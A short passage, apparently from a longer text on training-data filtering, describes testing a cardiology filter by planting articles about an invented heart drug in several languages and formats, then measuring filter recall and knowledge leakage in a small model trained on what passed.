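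A developer could combine the two by planting invented facts about a real subject. For example, 200 articles, some in German, some in everyday English and some as tables, might describe a made-up heart drug with a name that appears nowhere else. A cardiology filter should remove them all, so the developer could measure its recall for each form. If the developer then trained a small model on the articles that passed, anything it knew about the drug beyond guesswork would have to come from them. A model trained without the articles would be a clean reference. The developer would still have to sample the corpus to estimate how many real documents survived.
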